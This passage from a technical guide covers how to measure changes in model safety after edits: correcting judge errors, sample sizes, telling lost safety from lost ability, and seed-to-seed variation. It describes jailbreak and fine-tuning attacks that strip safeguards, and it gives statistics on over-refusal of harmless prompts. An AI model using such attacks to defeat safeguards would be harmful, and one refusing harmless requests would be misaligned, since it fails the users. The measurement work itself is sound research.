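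Its most useful result for safety deltas concerns repeated sampling. The Best-of-N attack makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request and succeeds if the judge flags any of them. In one comparison, correcting for false alarms moved it from the highest attack success rate to the lowest. False alarms accumulate in the same way in any metric that counts a request as harmful when at least one answer is flagged. Suppose a judge's false positive rate is 0.5% on the parent and 1% on the edited model, and neither model ever gives a harmful answer. With 100 answers per request, the expected rates are 39% and 63%, a delta of 24 points caused entirely by judge error.

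The correction in the paper multiplies the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful. For a one-shot rate, precision is TPR × a / ASR, so the product is TPR × a. The correction removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful answers the judge missed, so it can never raise an ASR, and it gives the true rate only if the judge misses none.

### Correcting the rate with human labels

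Two methods correct for both kinds of error. The older one comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen devised it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges. For a safety delta, it works like this:

1. People label a sample of answers from each model, without seeing the judge's verdicts or knowing which model wrote what.
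2. The tester compares these labels with the judge's and calculates the TPR and FPR separately for each model.
3. The judge labels all the answers, which gives a raw ASR for each model.
4. The tester solves the formula for the expected ASR to obtain the true rate:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

5. The corrected delta is the difference between the two corrected rates.

Suppose the true rates are again 3% and 15%, and the judge has a TPR of 0.90 on both models but an FPR of 5% on the parent and 10% on the edited model.

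| | Parent | Edited model | Delta (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ASR | 7.55% | 22% | +14.45 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 3% | 15% | +12 |
| Corrected with the parent's error rates | 3% | 20% | +17 |

For the edited model, the correct calculation is (0.22 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.15. With small samples, the raw ASR can fall below the estimated FPR, which makes the result negative. In that case, Lee and colleagues cut the interval off at zero.

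Prediction-powered inference takes a shorter route. It doesn't estimate the TPR and FPR at all, but measures the judge's net error on the labelled answers and subtracts it from the result for the full test:

corrected rate = judge's ASR on all answers + (human rate − judge's rate, on the labelled answers)

Suppose the judge flags 22% of 2,000 answers from the edited model. In a random sample of 200 of these answers, the judge flags 46 (23%) and people find 32 harmful (16%). The corrected rate is 22 + (16 − 23) = 15%.

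A refinement called PPI++ weights the judge's contribution by a number λ:

corrected rate = human rate on the labelled answers + λ × (judge's ASR on the other answers − judge's rate on the labelled answers)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 counts the judge's verdicts in full. When there are many unlabelled answers, the best λ is about J × a(1 − a) / [p(1 − p)], where p is the rate at which the judge flags answers. For the edited model here, the best λ is about 0.59. A useless judge has a J of zero, so it gets no weight. The Rogan-Gladen formula instead divides by J, so its estimate becomes very unstable as J approaches zero.

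The methods also differ in what they require of the labelled sample. Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample of the answers in the test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) assumes one. The Rogan-Gladen correction still works if the share of harmful answers in the labelled sample differs from that in the test, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. A tester can therefore add extra harmful answers to the sample when they are rare. This fails if the tester picks them from the answers the judge flagged, because the judge will then appear to miss nothing.

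### Borrowed error rates

Because the Rogan-Gladen correction tolerates such differences, it is tempting to label answers from the parent once and reuse the error rates for every edited version. In the table above, this gave a delta of 17 points, further from the true 12 than the uncorrected 14.45. The error in the edited model's rate, if a is its true rate and the tester borrows the parent's error rates, is

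[a × (change in TPR) + (1 − a) × (change in FPR)] / J of the parent

so a poor judge magnifies any mismatch.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this with real model answers to biology questions from the MMLU-Pro test. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without its final choice and decided whether it led to the correct answer. According to the answer key, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B.

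| Method | Gemma minus Qwen (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | |
| Raw judge | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, each model's own labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. The raw difference of −12.7 already had the wrong sign, and correcting it with Qwen's error rates changed it to about −33 (−12.7 / 0.38). This correction could not have fixed the sign. When both models share one set of error rates, the FPR cancels and the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J, so it keeps the raw sign whenever J is positive.

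No method worked well, so it is better to replace a judge this poor than to correct for its errors. The Rogan-Gladen interval, calculated with separate judge error rates for each model, was too wide to be useful. The PPI++ estimate had the right direction but was too large, and its interval excluded the true value.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and treating a clear difference in J as a warning against sharing error rates. This check can miss cases where sharing distorts the result. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, but shared rates still turned a true difference of +0.3 points into an estimate of −8.9, with an interval that excluded zero. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, J is exactly equal and the judge's errors still create a difference of 14 points. TPR and FPR therefore need to be compared separately, which Fiedler's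 checklist makes possible by asking for both.

These experiments measured correctness and compared two unrelated models. A parent and its edited version usually have more in common, so the judge's error rates on their answers may be closer. Confirming this for a particular edit requires labelling answers from both models.

### How many labels each model needs

The number of labels depends on how precise the delta must be. For the Rogan-Gladen correction, Lee and colleagues give the variance of a corrected rate as

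[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − a)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + a² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / J²

where n is the number of answers the judge labels, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful answers that people label. The first term becomes negligible when the judge labels many thousands of answers. If people label a random sample of m answers, m₀ is about (1 − a)m and m₁ about am, and the variance simplifies to

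[(1 − a) × FPR(1 − FPR) + a × TPR(1 − TPR)] / (J² × m)

In the running example, this is 0.141/m for the edited model and 0.068/m for the parent. If we treat the two samples as independent, the variance of the delta is the sum, 0.208/m. (Testing both models on the same prompts changes this, as a later section explains.) For a margin of error of ±5 points, 1.96 × √(0.208/m) must equal 0.05, so m is about 320 labels per model.

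Using only the human labels instead gives a variance of a(1 − a)/m for each model and 0.157/m for the delta. With the best λ, PPI++ multiplies each model's variance by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. Here r² is 0.48 for the edited model and 0.30 for the parent.

| Method | Labels per model for a margin of ±5 points |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 320 |
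| Human labels alone | 241 |
| PPI++ | 134 |

In safety tests, where harmful answers are rare, the Rogan-Gladen correction typically needs more human labels than using no judge at all. Under Lee and colleagues' formula, correcting a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10 beats human labels alone only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on human preference data from Chatbot Arena beat human labels alone. The correction is still valuable if a tester can easily add known harmful answers.

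Smaller samples are of little use. With 48 labels per model, the Rogan-Gladen margin in this example would be 13 points, wider than the 12-point effect. Crayton had the same problem with 48 labels per prompt, where the corrected effect was 3.2 points with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. Crayton calculates that just detecting a difference between FPRs of 20% and 30% takes about 292 harmless answers on each side.

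The figure of 134 is also a minimum. It rises towards 241 if the judge is worse than expected, and only about four of the parent's 134 answers would be harmful, which is too few to trust the approximation. On a standard test of 400 requests, labelling every answer from both models takes 800 labels and gives a margin of about 4 points without any correction for judge errors. This is often the better choice for a single important comparison.

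Testers who can't afford to label that many answers can concentrate on doubtful ones, provided they also label some that weren't flagged. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed models for finance, did this with two judges that agreed on 91.6% of answers. One of the researchers labelled all 252 answers on which the judges disagreed and a sample of 252 on which they agreed, then weighted the two groups by how common they were, so each labelled agreement counted for about 11 answers. Labelling some of the agreed answers is essential, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. For a safety delta, a tester should sample both groups separately from the parent and the edited model and calculate the weights for each model.

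## Telling lost safety from lost ability

Even an error-free judge can't show why a score changed. An edit can damage a model so badly that it neither refuses nor helps, which can look like lost safety on one measure and improved safety on another. The table gives invented scores for four versions of a model. The refusal count comes from a phrase list, the harm score is the StrongREJECT average (from 0 to 1), and the utility test uses general-knowledge questions.

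| Version | Harmful requests refused | Harm score | Utility test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and able | 95% | 0.04 | 60% |
| Unsafe and able | 10% | 0.80 | 58% |
| Broken but compliant | 5% | 0.10 | 15% |
| Broken and silent | 0% | 0.00 | 0% |

The broken but compliant model begins with "Sure" and then rambles. The silent one returns empty answers, which contain no refusal phrases. Someone who only counted refusals would conclude that three of the four models had lost nearly all their safety, and would call the silent model the safest if they only looked at the harm score. Identifying the one dangerous model and the one that is safe and still works requires both the harm score and the utility test.

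### What a graded score adds

StrongREJECT gives zero to both refusals and answers with the lowest marks for being specific and convincing. Souly and colleagues designed it this way because a model must be both willing and able to help in order to give a harmful answer. To check the scoring, five paid workers labelled 1,361 answers. Compared with their labels, on a scale from 0 to 1, matching refusal phrases overstated harm by 0.484 on average and StrongREJECT by 0.012.

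This gap exists partly because jailbreaks tend to make models less capable. Souly and colleagues tried 37 of them on Dolphin, a model whose developers had trained away its refusals, so only its ability could change. The jailbreaks that most reduced refusals in safety-trained models tended to lower both the quality of Dolphin's answers and GPT-4o's accuracy on harmless exam questions.

A phrase list and a judge can disagree almost completely about whether an attack succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training text, such as Zulu. Across three models, it succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a phrase list and 2.7% according to a judge using StrongREJECT's criteria. They read one model's 50 final answers and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

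SORRY-Bench, by Xie and colleagues, counts any answer without substantial help as a refusal, even an empty "Sure, here is my response". A broken model therefore has a high refusal rate on SORRY-Bench but a low one under a judge that matches answers against a list of refusal phrases.

Some answers that neither refuse nor do harm are coherent. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares a list of refusal patterns with Llama Guard 3 on 91,090 answers to harmful requests. The two disagreed on 9,653 answers, and 92% of those matched no refusal pattern but were rated safe by Llama Guard. In one of the paper's fine-tuning experiments, 535 of 1,800 answers were of this kind. Only one of the 535 was degenerate text, and two thirds contained an explicit legal or ethical warning. The paper therefore measures refusal, harm and coherence separately.

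### A limit on lost ability

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested 21 open models under nine kinds of modification. Eight were forms of fine-tuning, including two on harmless text, and the ninth altered the model's internal representations while it ran. For each model and form of fine-tuning, they tried 40 settings and discarded every version whose accuracy on MMLU-Pro had fallen by more than 10% from the unmodified model's. They then reported the highest StrongREJECT score among the remaining versions. (A later section covers the bias that comes from reporting the worst of many configurations.)

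The limit is meant to prevent a search for the highest harm score from selecting a model that agrees to everything but has become too weak to give practical help. When Hossain and colleagues relaxed the limit to 20%, harm scores rose further, most noticeably for two small Qwen3 models. When they removed it, the fully fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B with the highest harm score had an MMLU-Pro accuracy of 18%, down from 59%, on a test where guessing would give about 10%.

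Maximising the StrongREJECT score led to a badly damaged model, even though StrongREJECT is meant to give useless answers low marks. This probably happened because the judge rates how specific and convincing an answer is without checking that it is correct. Detailed but wrong instructions can score well, so a graded harm score doesn't replace a utility test.

Hossain and colleagues also examined whether different measures change together across 48 combinations of model and modification. A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures rank the changes in the same order, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

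| Measure compared with StrongREJECT | Rank correlation of the changes |
|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 0.71 |
| SafetyGap (help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks) | 0.66 |
| Policy-Eval (based on the scoring in the 2023 fine-tuning study) | 0.54 |
| MMLU-Pro | −0.39 |

The safety measures broadly agree, but with a correlation of 0.54, two edits can easily rank in a different order depending on the measure. Versions that lost more ability tended to gain more on the harm score (correlation −0.39), so Hossain and colleagues' description of changes in safety and ability as largely independent is a little strong. If we treat the 48 combinations as independent, the 95% interval for this second correlation runs from about −0.61 to −0.12.

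The limit also relies on MMLU-Pro to represent ability in general. In the 28 cases where the MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10%, scores on four other tests (instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding) each fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. A fall in MMLU-Pro usually comes with wider damage. But the limit depends on other abilities being intact when MMLU-Pro holds steady, and these figures don't establish that because they cover only cases where it fell.

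A harm score can also make a weak model look resistant. The average score is a product:

average harm score = share of requests not refused × average quality of those answers

After malicious modifications, Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84. Their refusal rates were 12% and 10%, so the average quality of their other answers was 0.76 / 0.88 = 0.86 for the small model and 0.84 / 0.90 = 0.93 for the large one. The small model would have scored 0.88 × 0.93 = 0.82 if its answers had been as good as the large model's. Refusals therefore account for only about 0.02 of the 0.08 gap, and worse answers account for the rest.

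The reference model can also be the less capable one. The unmodified base version of Mistral-7B had a harm score of 0.31, and four of the ten answers that Hossain and colleagues read were incoherent. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, none of the ten were incoherent, so part of the rise in the harm score probably comes from a gain in ability.

### Can selecting on ability bias the comparison?

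A model's ability after an edit is a result of the edit, and statisticians warn against selecting cases by such results. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show that doing so can bias an estimated effect in either direction and by any amount. They imagine a class that encourages students to vote. If researchers look only at students who have little interest in politics afterwards, those who took the class are the ones who stayed uninterested despite it, so the class may seem to reduce voting.

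A limit on lost ability can have the same effect. Suppose a tester fine-tunes a model on two datasets, each with a gentle and a harsh setting, and neither gentle run reduces ability:

| | ASR, gentle | ASR, harsh | MMLU-Pro loss, harsh | Average ASR | Average ASR with a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 10% | 40% | 15% | 25% | 10% |
| Dataset B | 10% | 40% | 8% | 25% | 25% |

The datasets do equal damage to safety, but B looks 15 points worse because the limit removes A's harsh run.

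TamperBench addresses a different question, which is how harmful a model someone can make without losing much ability. The answer is 10% for A and 40% for B, and the difference matters to anyone worried about capable attackers. The limit on lost ability is part of what TamperBench measures, so it doesn't bias the result. But the result doesn't show that B's text does more to weaken refusals. Publishing the scores with and without the limit, as Hossain and colleagues do, lets readers answer both questions.

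Chance also affects which versions pass. Hossain and colleagues used 560 MMLU-Pro questions, so a model that starts at 59% can lose 33 correct answers before it reaches the limit. One that starts at 18% can lose only 10, a loss that could easily happen by chance.

Calculating the ASR after dropping incoherent answers raises the same problem for individual answers. Coppock (2018), in *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments*, discusses a study in which election officials received emails from senders with Latino or non-Latino white names. They replied to 64.8% of the emails from Latino names and 70.5% of the others, so comparing friendliness only among the replies compares different sets of officials. One remedy is to count a missing reply as unfriendly, which changed the estimated effect of a Latino name from −3.5 points to −6.1. StrongREJECT similarly gives a score of zero to both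 refusals and nonsense.

Another remedy is to compare only officials who would have replied to either name. Coppock can't identify them with certainty, because each official received only one email, but testers of language models can give every request to both models. Suppose the parent answers all 400 requests coherently and 20 of its answers (5%) are harmful, while the edited model answers only 200 coherently and 20 of those answers (10%) are harmful. The apparent doubling in compliance disappears if the parent's 20 harmful answers were all to those same 200 requests, because its rate on them was then also 10%. This comparison leaves out the other 200 requests, so the tester should also report how many answers were incoherent.

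### The side effects of a protective edit

Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) is an edit meant to make models safer. It trains a model to lose hazardous knowledge, then trains it further so that later fine-tuning cannot easily restore that knowledge. The main measure of success was WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, on which the biology version of the model scored about 25%, no better than guessing.

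Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, ran a wider set of tests on two published versions and their parent, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. (The next section covers their results with different seeds.)

| Test | Parent | TAR, version 1 | TAR, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
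| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests fulfilled) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| HEx-PHI (harmful answers) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

The models had almost stopped solving school mathematics problems, often because they wrote nonsense, and they complied with more harmful requests than before. Neither problem was visible from the WMDP score alone.

Nonsense is unlikely to explain the rise on SORRY-Bench, because the benchmark counts it as refusal. Qi and colleagues suggest that TAR's training made the model forget its earlier refusal training, as ordinary fine-tuning can. They had no control edit with the same amount of ordinary training, so the results can't separate the effect of TAR's method from that of the additional training.

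The WMDP score was itself sensitive to the test format. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in Llama's chat template and extracted the choices from the full written answers, version 1 scored above 45%. Version 2 still scored low, but its answers to harmless questions were often garbled. Qi and colleagues asked the parent and both versions 100 harmless biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and measured the perplexity of the answers with another model, GPT-2. The perplexity was 3.8 for the parent, 5.0 for version 1 and 16.4 for version 2. Perplexity misses some kinds of broken text, such as an endlessly repeated phrase, which is easy to predict.

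The choice of utility test also matters. MMLU scores fell by only about 16% in relative terms, so both versions would have passed a 20% limit on that test despite losing nearly all their ability at school mathematics. In TamperBench, a published TAR model scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the same Llama model without TAR. Some of that loss came from not following the answer format, but the TAR model still scored only 24% when a grader read its full answers.

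Hossain and colleagues then applied the 10% limit relative to TAR's own 18%, so a modified version could pass with very little ability left. TAR's worst-case harm score was 0.12 lower than the unprotected model's. Some of this difference is real resistance, because the TAR model refused 38% of requests on average after malicious modifications, compared with 10% for the unprotected model. The rest may be lost ability. To measure how much ability a protective edit removes, a tester needs to compare ability with that of the model before the edit.

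### Models that refuse too much

An edited model can also look safer because it has started refusing harmless requests. Tests made only of harmful requests can't detect this, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) can detect it because it includes 250 safe prompts that a model should answer, along with 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Many of the safe prompts resemble unsafe ones in wording or mention sensitive topics. For instance, a question about how to kill a computer process shares a verb with a question about murder.

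Ordinary utility tests can miss needless refusals because their questions don't sound dangerous. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) examines defences for language models that generate text by diffusion rather than one token at a time. Two of these defences kept refusals below 1% on science, mathematics and coding tests, but raised refusals of XSTest's safe prompts by 8.3 and 16.1 percentage points.

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) measured both sides of a safety edit. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the jailbreak prompts that most often succeeded against it, paired with safe answers the model had also given to those prompts. Their control edit used the same number of ordinary harmless requests, paired with the model's own answers. In a mixed version, they alternated the jailbreaks with harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks.

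| Version | ASR on jailbreaks | Refusals, harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks | Refusals, plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Control edit | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Jailbreaks only | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |

Training on jailbreaks alone cut the ASR by 9.4 points but raised refusals of harmless lookalikes by 61.4. The control edit raised them by only 10, so most of the increase came from the safety examples. A simple way to combine the two columns is

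separation = (100% − ASR) − refusals of harmless lookalikes

This measure is 66 points for the parent, 14 for the version trained only on jailbreaks and 46 for the mixed one. The edits reduced harmful answers mainly by making the model refuse anything that resembled a jailbreak, and they made it worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The measure is rough, because an answer to a jailbreak can be harmless without being a refusal.

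Excessive refusal can also look like lost ability. Hossain and colleagues found that after T-Vaccine, another protective edit, a Llama model scored 7% on MMLU-Pro when given no worked examples, partly because it refused to answer the questions.

Safety edits are easier to compare when they cause similar amounts of over-refusal. *Steer2Edit* (2026) makes this comparison for Llama-2-7B-Chat, using about 1,000 harmless prompts from OR-Bench that were chosen because cautious models often refuse them. The unedited model refused 60.1% of these prompts. Increasing the steering strength raised its average safety score from 49.9% to 80.1%, but it also raised the refusal rate to 76.0%. Converting the steering vector into changes to selected parts of the weights gave a safety score of 88.1% and a refusal rate of 66.4%. At nearly the same refusal rate, 65.8%, ordinary steering scored only 60.5% on safety.

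## How much results vary between seeds, software and repeated runs

Testers who repeat the work with the same reference model, test and judge will still get a slightly different safety delta each time. The difference can come from the prompts, the sampled answers, the training run or the software, and each source needs a different remedy.

### Four sources of variation

| Source | What differs on a repeat | What reduces it |
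|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Which harmful requests are on the list | More prompts |
| Answers | Which tokens the model happens to sample | More answers per prompt, or more prompts |
| Training | The seed, which sets the order of the examples and other random choices | More training runs |
| Software and template | The training library, chat template or type of processor | Keeping them fixed, or repeating the work with several |

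Suppose a tester trains S models with one recipe, gives each the same N prompts and samples K answers per prompt. The variance of the average ASR is roughly

σ²(training) / S + σ²(prompts) / N + σ²(answers) / (N × K × S)

where each σ² is the variance from one source. Software has no term because a single set-up shifts every run by the same unknown amount, which no averaging removes.

If a fine-tuned model has an ASR of 20% on 400 prompts, with one answer each, sampling prompts and answers gives a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 400), or 2 points. If the standard deviation between training seeds is 3 points, the total is √(2² + 3²) = 3.6 points. Using four times as many prompts reduces the total only to 3.2, and adding more can't bring it below 3. Averaging the ASR of four models trained with different seeds, still on 400 prompts, reduces it to 2.5 or less.

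Whether variation between training runs matters depends on the claim. A company about to deploy one fine-tuned model only needs to know how that model behaves. But a researcher who says that a dataset makes models less safe is describing every model the training recipe could have produced, and a single run provides only one sample of those models.

Adding prompts from the same source also doesn't show which source to use. It only makes the estimate for that source more precise. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model on school mathematics and averaged its harmfulness over several training settings. On average, the fine-tuned model was much less harmful than its parent on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on BeaverTails-Intent, another set of unsafe prompts.

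### Testing the same model again

Fraser and colleagues ran each model five times on SORRY-Bench's 440 requests at a temperature of 0.7. The fine-tuned models' scores generally varied more than those of the unedited models, enough that a lucky or unlucky run could change a researcher's interpretation. When asked to insult Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama model scolded the user in one run and wrote xenophobic abuse in another.

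Answers are likely to vary more after an edit that weakens refusal. If a model complies with a request with probability p, the variance of a single answer's label is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. A cautious parent model has a p close to zero for most requests, so its answers add little noise. The edit moves p closer to 0.5 for some requests. If a tester can collect only a few extra answers to estimate a one-shot rate, it is therefore usually better to collect them from the edited model.

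Larsen measured the variation for individual requests. The share of requests that received different labels, 18% to 28%, pools four temperatures. Keeping the temperature fixed and changing only the seed gives lower figures, which mostly rise with temperature:

| Temperature | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
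| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Larsen's judge labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance, and many of these flips are between neighbouring labels. Counting partial answers as refusals reduces the average pooled flip rate from 24.9% to 11.4%, and counting them as compliance reduces it to 17.8%. The judge also caused some flips. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer five times at temperature zero for 154 requests, but for 9 of those requests the judge did not give the identical answers the same label. For Llama, this happened with only 1 request in 643.

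Larsen concludes that testing each request once is insufficient for a reliable safety assessment. That is right if the goal is to learn which requests a model refuses, but an average is much more stable than the individual labels. Suppose a quarter of the 876 requests were coin flips and the rest never changed. The standard deviation of the ASR from sampling would be √(219 × 0.25) / 876, or about 0.8 points. On a test of 100 requests with the same proportion of coin flips, it would be 2.5 points, which is enough to matter when the delta is small.

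### Training again with a new seed

Fraser and colleagues found the widest range between training seeds, 73% to 82%, in the small Llama model after four passes through Dolly. The difference is about 40 of the 440 requests.

Sampling alone is unlikely to explain a gap that wide. At a rate near 78%, the results of five tests of one model would typically differ by at most about 5 points, so the training seed probably contributed. But this was the widest gap among many combinations of model, dataset and number of passes, so a typical gap would be smaller.

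The direction of the effect was much more stable than its size. For both open models and both datasets, fine-tuning substantially raised the harmfulness score with every seed, although new seeds can't resolve the doubt about whether those models had any safety training to begin with. Smaller differences were less reliable. The fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher who tested one model at each temperature could have found the opposite. GPT-4o-mini became safer on average after fine-tuning on Alpaca, but its results also varied widely between the five seeds.

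In other studies, the variation between seeds is much smaller than the effect. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) tested part of BECON, an edit that makes a model harder to fine-tune for harmful purposes. On a Qwen model, with three seeds for each of three datasets, harmful answers fell by 10.9 to 26.6 points, with a standard deviation of at most 1.5 points. One run per dataset would have been enough to show that this version of the edit worked.

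Some researchers resample answers from a trained model because retraining with several seeds is expensive. For this reason, *SHARD* (2026), which presents a safety training method, sampled five answers per prompt from each fixed adapter. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't replace retraining. Resampling reduces only the last term in the variance formula. Fraser and colleagues describe the trade-off between single runs on five models and five runs on one model. Testing five models gives a better idea of how widely a result holds, but a single run per model can't separate differences between models from differences between seeds.

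Even several fine-tuning seeds leave out one kind of variation, because all the runs start from the same parent. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured what this omits. They used 25 mixtures of pretraining data and took three 1-billion-weight models for each, which other researchers had pretrained with different seeds. They gave every model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. They then sampled 20 answers from each model to about 3,200 jailbreak prompts and divided up the variation in how often the models failed to refuse:

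| Source | Share of the variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of pretraining data | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Seed of the safety training | 19% | 11% to 37% |

The intervals are too wide to rank the sources of variation with confidence, but they do show that the pretraining run contributes a meaningful share. Repeating an edit on one parent model can't measure that share. Findings about Llama-3.1-8B, for example, describe only the one pretraining run that Meta released.

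Setting the seed doesn't guarantee the same model either. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, data and starting weights, but on their own processors. After safety training, the three models were barely more alike in which jailbreaks worked on them than models trained with different seeds. Tiny numerical differences had grown during training. Fine-tuning is much shorter, so the same seed may reproduce a fine-tuned model more closely, but they didn't test this.

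### Two protective edits, measured again

Seeds matter most when a claim depends on an attack failing. In their 2024 study of protective edits, Qi and colleagues repeated the published tests of TAR and Representation Noising (RepNoise). RepNoise trains a model so that its internal representations of harmful text resemble random noise. Its developers had reported that a protected Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on harmful examples.

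Qi and colleagues used the developers' released model, code, data, settings and harmfulness classifier, and changed only the order of the fine-tuning examples, shuffling them with five different seeds. The original code never shuffled the examples and always chose the most probable token when generating answers, so every repetition gave the same result, which was not evidence of stability. Separately, Qi and colleagues varied the training library for both edits and the prompt template for TAR. TAR's scores are accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing gives 25%.

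| Edit | What changed | Originally reported | Measured again |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | Five seeds | Over 90% of harmful questions refused | In two settings, the worst run was almost as harmful as the unprotected model |
| RepNoise | Training library | As above | About as harmful as the unprotected model |
| TAR, version 2 | Five seeds | About 25% in two attacks, about 45% in a third | Highest run above 60% in all three |
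| TAR, version 1 | Chat template and method of reading answers | About 25% | Above 45% |

The published figures for both edits fell within the range of the five new runs, so the original teams had measured correctly. However, each figure was a single result from the favourable side of a wide range. For TAR, the highest scores were close to the model's accuracy before any protection.

A developer who claims that an edit withstands attack should look at the highest (worst) of the five runs, because an attacker who fails can try again. If each run had a 30% chance of breaking the protection, at least one of five would succeed 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). Someone estimating the average effect of fine-tuning should use the mean, because the highest run exaggerates that effect.

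Qi and colleagues kept the model, data and listed settings the same but replaced the developers' own training program with a widely used one. The programs still differed in details, including which tokens counted towards the training loss. Fine-tuning with the widely used program removed the protection more consistently. Two groups can therefore use the same published settings and train different models, and running more seeds within either program wouldn't reveal the difference.

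The template result combines two changes, because with the chat template the model also tended to write full answers instead of starting with a letter. Qi and colleagues got similar results whether GPT-4o or people read the model's choices from the text, and the score was high with all three seeds. Version 2 of TAR didn't show the same jump, so the size of a template effect can differ even between two versions of the same protected model.

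### A ranking that depended on the first seed

In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published a check on their own comparison of RepNoise with BECON. To save computing, they had used only one seed for their main results on attacks on released models, and RepNoise had beaten BECON in some of them. They repeated two of those comparisons with three seeds. The harmful score is the percentage of 699 harmful requests whose answers a classifier labels unsafe, so lower is better.

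| Attack | Edit | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 | 14.84 |
| A | BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 | 1.66 |
| B | RepNoise | 9.63 | 46.21 | 42.20 | 32.68 | 20.06 |
| B | BECON | 34.33 | 33.05 | 32.90 | 33.43 | 0.79 |

With the first seed, RepNoise looked safer than BECON by 12 points under attack A and 25 points under attack B. With each of the other two seeds, BECON was safer under both attacks.

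The three-seed averages don't establish the opposite ranking. BECON leads by 6.8 points under attack A, which is small compared with RepNoise's standard deviation of 14.8 from only three runs. Under attack B, the averages are less than a point apart. The methods differ much more clearly in consistency. BECON's scores stayed within 3 points of one another, while RepNoise's ranged over 29 points under one attack and 37 under the other. A developer worried about a persistent attacker therefore has a reason to prefer BECON even where the averages are equal.

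The choice of comparisons to repeat also favours BECON. The paper describes the two repeated comparisons as the ones where RepNoise did better, but its main tables show RepNoise ahead in four of twelve results. The team repeated the two of those four with the largest gaps, and none of the comparisons that BECON had won. Results selected for being unusually bad for one method tend to improve when repeated, even if the method hasn't changed. Repeating some of BECON's wins would have tested whether RepNoise had been unlucky in those comparisons.

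### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

Even at temperature zero, where a model makes no random choices, identical requests often get different answers. This happens because computers round numbers, and the order in which they add numbers affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

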